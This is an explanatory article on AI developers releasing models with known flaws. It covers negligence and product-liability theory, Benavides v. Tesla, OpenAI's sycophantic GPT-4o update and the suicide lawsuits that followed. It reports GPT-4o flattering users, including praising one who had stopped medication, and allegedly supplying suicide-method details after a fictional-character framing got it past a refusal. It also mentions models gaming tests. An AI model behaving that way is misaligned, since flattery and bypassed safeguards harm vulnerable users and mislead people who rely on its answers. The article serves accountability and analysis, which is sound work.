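# Developers knowingly releasing AI models with known flaws

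## What a known flaw is, and four ways to explain the harm it causes

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI release new models several times a year. Before each release, their staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test the model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and they nearly always find some. The developer fixes what it can, then decides whether to hold the model back, release it with extra safeguards, release it as it stands, or keep it for its own employees. Occasionally people are harmed by a flaw that someone at the company had already seen. Two of the better-known disputes of this kind are over OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chatbot model that flattered its users, and xAI's Grok, which made sexualised images of real people on request.

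A known flaw is a specific fault in a model or its safeguards that the developer had evidence of before it decided to release the model or keep using it. Safeguards are the measures added around the model to prevent harm, such as filters, monitoring and age checks. The fault must be specific because everyone in the industry knows in a general way that AI systems go wrong. A developer that learns of a fault only after release did not release a known flaw, but if it then leaves the model running, it has made a second decision, this time with evidence of the fault. Release means making the model available to people outside the company. Internal use, by the company's own staff and systems, can also harm outsiders.

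### How a model gets from training to release

Engineers build a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in two main stages. First they train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, slightly adjusting the billions of numbers (parameters) that make up the model after each wrong guess. The resulting model writes fluently but will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a bomb. In the second stage, post-training, engineers show the model examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters or other models score highly. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a growing share of recent improvement comes from post-training techniques.

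A developer learns how its model behaves by testing it, because no one writes that behaviour down as a list of rules that a colleague could check line by line. Staff run large sets of automated questions, hire people to attack the model, invite outside evaluators, and sometimes give it to a small share of users first. They publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. Many developers also compare the results with their own safety framework, a set of published rules on which findings call for safeguards, delay or a halt. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and add that most of this risk management remains voluntary. After the tests and any comparison with a framework, executives approve the release or hold it.

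Testing and repair cannot remove every fault from a model. People can type an unlimited variety of things, and testers can try only a sample. A model that answers a billion messages a day and fails once in a million fails a thousand times a day, but a test of ten thousand questions would probably miss the fault. Competence in one area also doesn't reliably predict competence in another. In February 2026, the leading models could answer expert-level science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture. Tests have become less trustworthy because models more often distinguish them from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Repairs also have side effects. For example, a model that engineers train to refuse every question about overdoses will also refuse to answer a nurse's questions about them.

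Releasing a model with a known flaw does not by itself show wrongdoing, because every developer that tests honestly finds flaws. The developer with the shortest list may have looked least. A court or regulator that treated knowledge alone as guilt would give companies a reason not to look for flaws. In 2025, several companies released models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they added safeguards because of that result. Whether those releases were responsible depends on how good the safeguards were.

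### Grades of knowledge

A developer's knowledge of a flaw can range from a suspicion that it exists to a list of people it has injured or killed, and people arguing about blame often make the mistake of treating these as the same.

The weakest grade of knowledge is a vague doubt, as when a tester reports that the new version feels slightly off but cannot say more. The developer can't identify a fix from that or estimate the total harm to users, and most releases probably go out despite a few such remarks. Still, a remark like this gives the developer a reason to look further, which usually takes little effort.

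A developer can use a measured failure rate to predict the scale of the harm. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 messages from simulated users in distress and it gives dangerous advice in 30 of its replies. The rate is 3%, and anyone who knows roughly how many distressed people use the product can estimate how many will get such advice in a week. In a specific warning, someone with relevant expertise also explains how the flaw will lead to harm, and often suggests a remedy. Once users or bystanders have reported harm, the developer no longer has to predict whether it will happen and is deciding whether to let it continue.

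These grades do not always match how worried a developer should be. A vague doubt about something catastrophic can deserve more attention than a precise failure rate for something trivial, and specific warnings are sometimes wrong. Knowledge of a flaw may also be divided within the company. One team may have the failure rate and another the user complaints, while the executive who signs the release may have seen neither. Business ethicists call this the problem of "many hands". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies it to AI agents (models that take a series of actions with software tools), where instructions from the developer, the user and other agents all contribute to one outcome.

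### Four explanations

When a known flaw leads to harm, people explain it in four main ways, each with a favoured remedy. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes, the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They added a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and competition that shaped choices earlier in the chain.

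"Accident" is an awkward word for harm from a flaw the developer knew about. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one person placed unintended but negligent harm somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the word still allowed for blame, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they were accidents. For known flaws, it seems better to split the category into two events, the model's misbehaviour and the company's decision to release the model anyway.

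The misbehaviour is an alignment failure if the model acts in ways that its developer did not intend and had tried to train out. The best argument for this explanation is that nobody at the company wanted the result and there is no reliable way to prevent it. Training rewards what raters approve of, which is only a proxy for what is good for the user, and the two differ in situations that no one thought to test. A fine would not produce a way to prevent the problem, so the remedy is better training and tests, and funding for the research behind them. An alignment failure explains why the model has the flaw, but not why the developer released it when it did.

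The charge of negligence concerns the decision to release the model. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken against a foreseeable harm. However the flaw arose, the developer had evidence of it and could have delayed the release, narrowed it, added a filter or plainly warned users. If it skipped a cheap precaution, it is responsible for the harm. One remedy is liability, which makes a company that saves money by skipping a precaution pay for the damage afterwards. Another is approval before release, which makes more sense where the damage could exceed what any company could pay or where no payment would put it right. This explanation is always vulnerable to hindsight, because after a disaster one ignored memo stands out as if it had been the only one.

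Some people explain the harm as misuse, because the user chose to make the harmful request. They argue that a general-purpose model is useful because it does what very different people ask, and that a developer could not make every abuse impossible without removing most of that usefulness. Their remedy is to control users through identity checks, usage limits and bans, and to prosecute those who do serious harm. Krook would make users strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for commonly known risks of AI agents, and would make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's guardrails. He would also make developers strictly liable where the harm is to the public at large. The misuse explanation is weakest when the developer had predicted the misuse from its own tests, and it explains little when the user is the person who got hurt.

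The last explanation, the structural one, is that incentives shared by all competitors, more than any one firm's choice, produced the harm. The best argument for it is a thought experiment in which more careful people replace one company's executives. If a less careful rival then takes the customers and releases the same flaw a month later, the careful company has lost business and prevented little harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than which event set it off. Game theorists have modelled such races formally. The remedy is rules that bind all competitors at once, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge how much this requires: an agreed definition of the problem, agreed limits, a technical way to monitor them and the political means to punish violations. The structural explanation can also be used to excuse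 everybody. One check is whether any competitor under the same pressure behaved better, which would show that the pressure could be resisted.

All four explanations can apply to the same event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make it a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash therefore involved a technical shortcoming (a brake that might trigger when it should not), a careless decision about it, and competitive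 pressure behind that decision. It also involved something close to misuse, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave out. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming a show on her phone. Federal investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the death, so they can't sensibly be assigned percentages that add up to 100%. The practical question is which cause someone can remove, and what that would take. Better engineering, a lawsuit and an industry-wide rule on emergency brakes are compatible.

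AI systems that act on their own make the sorting harder. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by a learning machine whose maker could not have predicted its behaviour. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that this autonomy can protect developers, deployers and users from blame, because each can say that they could not have foreseen the machine's particular act. It proposes that courts map the causal links between all the people and systems involved, and use the system's observable features as evidence about the humans behind it. For example, its safety architecture would be evidence of how much care its makers took. The gap is narrower for known flaws than the literature suggests, because the defence depends on unpredictability, and a developer that recorded the behaviour in a test report did predict at least that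 kind of behaviour.

### The negligence calculation

Lawyers often express negligence as a comparison of costs, an idea that American courts associate with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge. Write B for the cost of a precaution, L for the size of the possible harm, p₀ for the chance of that harm without the precaution and p₁ for the chance with it. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

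B < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

Suppose delaying a release to repair a flaw would cost a developer $20 million. The flaw might cause $2 billion in harm. The chance of that is 2% without the delay and 0.5% with it, so the delay would reduce the expected harm from $40 million to $10 million. Skipping the delay would be negligent because this $30 million reduction is greater than the cost.

On the same numbers, a developer can also release a known flaw without negligence. The delay costs $20 million, which is 1% of $2 billion, so it breaks even if it lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point. If engineers had no promising repair and three more weeks would have lowered the chance only from 2% to 1.5%, the developer would have spent $20 million to avoid $10 million in expected harm. Delay achieves little when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, however well documented it is. The developer may still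 have had other precautions available, such as releasing to fewer people, and the costs and benefits of each need a separate calculation.

Real cases rarely come with such figures, and judges normally instruct jurors on reasonable care without giving them a formula. How much the developer knew about the flaw matters here because it determines how well the developer could have estimated p₀. B is also open to dispute. If most of the $20 million is sales that would go to a rival during the delay, the company does lose that money, but much of it is the rival's gain, so society loses less than $20 million. An executive counting the company's loss and an economist counting society's could therefore reach opposite answers with the same formula, which is one place where the structural and negligence explanations overlap.

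### Product liability and Benavides v. Tesla

A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the company was careless, while one suing under strict product liability challenges the product itself and doesn't have to prove carelessness. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is disputed, because the standard American summary of the law, as Mukherjee and Chang note, refers to tangible personal property. A car plainly counts, and *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a car's driver-assistance software, is the clearest example of how a court divides the blame when the maker had a warning and the user behaved badly.

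The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts of a fatal Tesla crash and rules on which claims had enough evidence to go to a jury. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour for that kind of road and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible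 alert and did not brake.

Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road McGee was using. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, had urged six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were built for. Tesla did not respond. Tesla also had data showing that the system had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in his three months of ownership, and that he had often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and then into drive again.

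Florida courts recognise two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. The maker does not have to choose the safest possible design. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs' alternative was already on the market. Their experts testified that General Motors' Super Cruise would not engage outside the conditions GM had designed it for. That evidence also weakens any structural explanation of the crash, since a competitor selling to the same public had accepted the restriction.

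To prove a failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the warning was inadequate and that the inadequacy caused the injury. A maker has no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that every driver knows to watch the road. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead that of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She left it to the jury to decide whether that danger was obvious, pointing to the name "Autopilot" and to Elon Musk's public claims about the system. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers had thought the car could drive itself. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning normally cannot be the cause of an injury if the user never read it, unless the maker presented it in a way that kept the user from reading it. This further hurdle may matter for AI developers, because few chatbot users read the system card.

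An intervening act is something another person does between the maker's fault and the injury. Tesla's main defence was that McGee was the sole cause, since he had told the police that he looked down and ran the stop sign. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car. But an injury can have several legal causes, and each must be a substantial factor but need not be the main one. The plaintiffs argued that makers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that only a highly unusual or bizarre act by the driver would relieve Tesla of all liability. Judge Bloom left the question to the jury, finding enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers, including McGee, complacent. A user's misuse can therefore reduce the maker's share of the blame without eliminating it.

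In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million total was about $42.6 million, which Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the amount Tesla owed to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

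Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, not to compensate anyone, and they require a higher standard of proof. In Florida the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in cases about car design that means a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The developer's knowledge is therefore central. A plaintiff can win on strict liability without showing that the maker knew of the flaw, but is very unlikely to win punitive damages that way. Judge Bloom allowed the claim because there was evidence that Tesla had been warned, could have restricted Autopilot by location, and had declined to. A few months earlier, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a state appeals court had refused punitive damages against Tesla over Autopilot. Bloom distinguished that case partly because its record seemed to contain no such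 evidence.

Proof of that kind is usually in the defendant's own files. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have certain data from the crash, but an outside researcher then retrieved it. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate".

Judge Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the attorneys general of those states have backed the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber has also filed a brief opposing what it sees as a new duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard.

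The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law centre, makes the fullest case against the punitive award. It argues that punitive damages are inappropriate when a maker complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, and was less at fault than somebody else, and that Tesla meets all three conditions. It also calls the amount excessive and argues that punitive damages should not exceed compensation. The award is about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation and about 1.6 times the full $129 million.

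The point about industry standards matters most for AI. Driver assistance had published engineering standards in 2019, which Tesla could cite. Where an industry has few settled standards, "we complied" can come to mean "we did what our competitors did". If every developer releases models with the same known flaw, each can cite the others in its defence. Competitive pressure would then serve as a legal excuse. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* overcame that defence at trial largely because one competitor had done something different.

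## GPT-4o: a release over testers' doubts, and the lawsuits that followed

### The launch in May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that testers had squeezed the model's safety evaluations into one week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

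OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. A representative of the team that ran the tests told the Post anonymously that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat it. He said the team had prepared by rehearsing the tests and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said that in April the team had agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming.

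Given that fallback, the party invitations don't prove much, since OpenAI could have celebrated on the planned date with either version. The lack of time is a better criticism. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, a board that reviews the test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

OpenAI ran the tests under its Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic harms such as many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With three months instead of a week, the team might have learned more about those dangers but still nothing about how the model would respond to a lonely teenager. Employees had expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report that it should have failed. The article is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry in May 2024, but weak evidence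 that it knew of the flaw over which families are now suing.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after the launch and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. The update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users even when this was bad for them. When one user wrote of having stopped taking medication and of hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth so clearly. The example comes from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode by four former technology officials of US federal agencies. By OpenAI's estimate, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

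Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from a post-mortem that the company published on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company explains there that the score an answer receives in post-training combines several "reward signals", such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total score R of an answer is a weighted sum:

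R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the answer's rating on one signal, and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI did not publish these weights, but it said that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people tend to press thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

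A small change in the signals' weights can be enough to make training favour flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.62. If the main signal has 60% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

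OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes might have made the model sycophantic only in combination. That may be why engineers didn't notice the problem while they were building the update. They had tested many of the changes separately, including fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations), and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did.

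### The tests and the decision to launch

OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it, and most of the results were good. Its offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat and personality. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process.

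The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, so its results depended partly on the kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to get. Testing with more users would not have helped, because a person whose delusion ChatGPT has endorsed may be among the most satisfied users, and an average over all users would hide the few who came to harm.

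Experienced staff also talked to the model in informal tests they called "vibe checks". Some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had reacted positively, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

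OpenAI's rules at the time made that choice easy. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It used evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress between versions than to stop a release. A tester who disliked the model's personality had no agreed threshold to point to. OpenAI had designed its strictest checks to catch misuse, but this model harmed people by being too eager to please them.

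OpenAI released the update on Friday 25 April without announcing it beforehand, because it expected the changes to be subtle. Staff watched the feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

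OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely or an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish known limitations even for smaller updates. These commitments address the failure fairly directly, but Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

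### How much OpenAI knew about sycophancy

OpenAI wrote in the post-mortem that the launch was the wrong call and that it "didn't catch this before launch". Both can be true if nobody had yet understood what the testers' unease pointed to. In that case, OpenAI had only a vague doubt about the update and, strictly speaking, did not release a known flaw on 25 April. By Sunday it knew about the flaw, and it withdrew the update within about two days.

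There is reason to think the company knew more. It acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Georgetown Law also points to public test sets for sycophancy and to a 2023 study by Anthropic, a competitor, which found that the systems used to score answers often rate well-written flattery above the truth. OpenAI could quickly have connected its testers' dislike of the model's tone to this known risk and to a new reward that could plausibly increase it.

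That list is easy to make in hindsight, though. OpenAI did not say how often testers had expressed similar unease about updates that turned out well. Their remarks in April meant little if they complain about the tone of every new version, but probably should have stopped the launch if they rarely do. Georgetown Law asked for records that would help settle this, such as earlier internal messages about sycophancy, the update's test scores and the name of whoever approved it, which OpenAI did not give in its post-mortem.

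A charge of negligence over the April update doesn't depend heavily on those records, because precautions would have been so easy to take. The previous version was working, and few customers would have noticed a two-week delay to a supposedly subtle update. Running an existing sycophancy test would have been even easier. A vague doubt can justify precautions that require so little effort. It is uncertain how much they would have lowered the chance of harm. The public sycophancy tests mostly check whether a model changes its answer to match the user's stated opinion, and a model could do fairly well on them and still congratulate somebody for giving up medication.

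The model's behaviour was an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, since OpenAI had told its models not to flatter people and then accidentally trained this one to do it. The evidence for competitive pressure is more circumstantial. All chatbot companies have an incentive to build products that users enjoy, and Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from two weeks before the update that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. But neither the post-mortem nor the brief indicates that a rival's release forced OpenAI to publish this update when it did.

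### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety, and then about suicidal thoughts and attempts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

Adam died two weeks before the April update was released, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it described the restored version as more balanced. If the Raines are right, the April update exaggerated a fault that GPT-4o already had, and the rollback did not remove it.

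In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent, through sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, memory of intimate details and a tendency to prolong conversations. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods of suicide over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note to his parents. They acknowledge that it also sometimes provided crisis resources. The claims include strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair business practices.

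The Raines allege that Altman knowingly brought forward GPT-4o's launch in 2024 and bypassed safety protocols because of competition from Google and others. They also allege that employees overrode recommendations to delay the launch and that investors pressed for speed. Much of this goes well beyond the Washington Post's reporting, which described a compressed week of tests that OpenAI completed, and did not say that anyone had recommended a delay and been overruled. The employees and investors appear in the lawsuit as "John Does" because the family does not yet know who they are. The Raines make all their allegations about other people's conduct "upon information and belief", which means they believe the allegations are true but do not claim first-hand knowledge.

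The Raines' account of OpenAI's written instructions is easier to check, since OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. The Raines say that five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instead told the model to give users who brought it up a space to feel heard, and not to change the subject, leave the conversation or encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The Raines attribute both changes to a desire for engagement. A more charitable explanation is that a flat refusal can leave a distressed person feeling rejected at a dangerous moment. OpenAI's motive can't be determined from the wording of the instructions, though internal discussions from the time might reveal it.

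The most specific allegations in the case concern what OpenAI could have known about Adam himself. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The system was more than 50% confident about 181 of the messages and more than 90% confident about 23. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16. A single message with a score of 50% is weak evidence, but hundreds of flagged messages from one account, at a rate that climbed for months, would have worried any person who looked at them. The lawyers do not say that a person did look, and a court may have to decide whether a company "knows" what only its software has recorded.

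Those records also suggest a precaution, which was to block conversations about self-harm. The family said that OpenAI already used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block these conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If a jury accepts that, it would serve as proof that a safer design was practicable, much as General Motors' Super Cruise did in *Benavides*. OpenAI could reply that recognising a copied text is much easier than recognising a person at risk, and that ending a conversation with a suicidal user carries its own dangers.

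On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published a blog post about improving its safeguards, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. OpenAI also wrote that the safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and that it had learned this "over time", but it gave no date. The date matters for *Raine* because Adam's conversations were very long. If OpenAI had learned of the weakness before April 2025, the weakness would be a much clearer example of a known flaw than the sycophantic update.

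### OpenAI's misuse defence

In November 2025 OpenAI argued in court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement that Bloomberg reporter Metz quoted, he objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of violating its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

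The family's own account gives OpenAI some grounds to say that Adam got around a safeguard. In one exchange, ChatGPT at first resisted a question about methods and offered crisis resources, then answered after Adam said he was creating a fictional character. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT had suggested the fictional explanation to him shortly before, and that it had months of messages showing he was talking about himself.

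In *Benavides*, Tesla could likewise point to a manual that the driver had ignored, and the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the blame. OpenAI is in a weaker position on foreseeability because it tested its models' answers about suicide before releasing them and had written instructions for exactly this kind of conversation. A company can forbid a use in its terms and still expect it to happen, and terms of use seem especially unlikely to deter people in a suicidal crisis.

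OpenAI has a better argument on causation. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, because they regard it as an intervening act. The Raines would have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death of their son, who had told it that he had felt suicidal since he was about 11. A jury could find both that he was already at serious risk and that the chatbot made things worse.

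### The coordinated cases

Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". This charge is far more serious than anything OpenAI has admitted, because it would mean that staff identified this fault a year before the April update and told the people who decided on the launch. In the post-mortem, OpenAI acknowledged discussions about the risk of sycophancy without saying when they began or who took part.

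In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in August after long conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported the estate's claims that the chatbot had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother, that Altman "personally overrode safety objections", and that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. Adams's death is harder to explain as misuse because she was not the user and had agreed to no terms.

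On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve lawsuits for pretrial purposes as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge handle similar cases from several California counties, to avoid repeated arguments and conflicting rulings. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), OpenAI supported the request, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents the Adams estate, opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. The pause covered pleading challenges, in which a defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every alleged fact were true. These challenges are the usual way to get an early ruling on whether something is a product. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reported that the cases would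 proceed in San Francisco.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits and said it expected them to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His case differs from Adam Raine's in that, according to his family's lawyers, he was not in crisis until the conversations caused one.

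### Rulings on whether ChatGPT is a product

As of 1 December 2026, the San Francisco court had apparently not ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published that day, describes families still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Strict liability depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs in *Raine* argue that it is a defective one because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. California also has a risk-benefit test that is more generous to plaintiffs than Florida's version in *Benavides*. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is instead a service or speech,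 the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, and evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew would matter much more.

The closest ruling so far is about another company's chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. A mother brought the lawsuit over her son's suicide after he used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Conway dismissed only one claim, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She treated the app as a product where the claims came from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

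Some of the complaints about ChatGPT fit that distinction easily. The lack of an automatic cut-off, the memory feature and the absence of effective age checks all look like parts of a design. Sycophancy is harder to classify. Users encounter it only in the words of particular answers, which OpenAI could describe as expression, but it comes from the weights that engineers gave to different rewards, and it appears across millions of conversations on unrelated subjects. The April update is useful evidence for the plaintiffs because OpenAI itself said that it changed the amount of sycophancy by changing the training, then removed it by restoring an older version, which sounds more like a design than an opinion. Conway's decision, however, came at an early stage and does not bind a California court.

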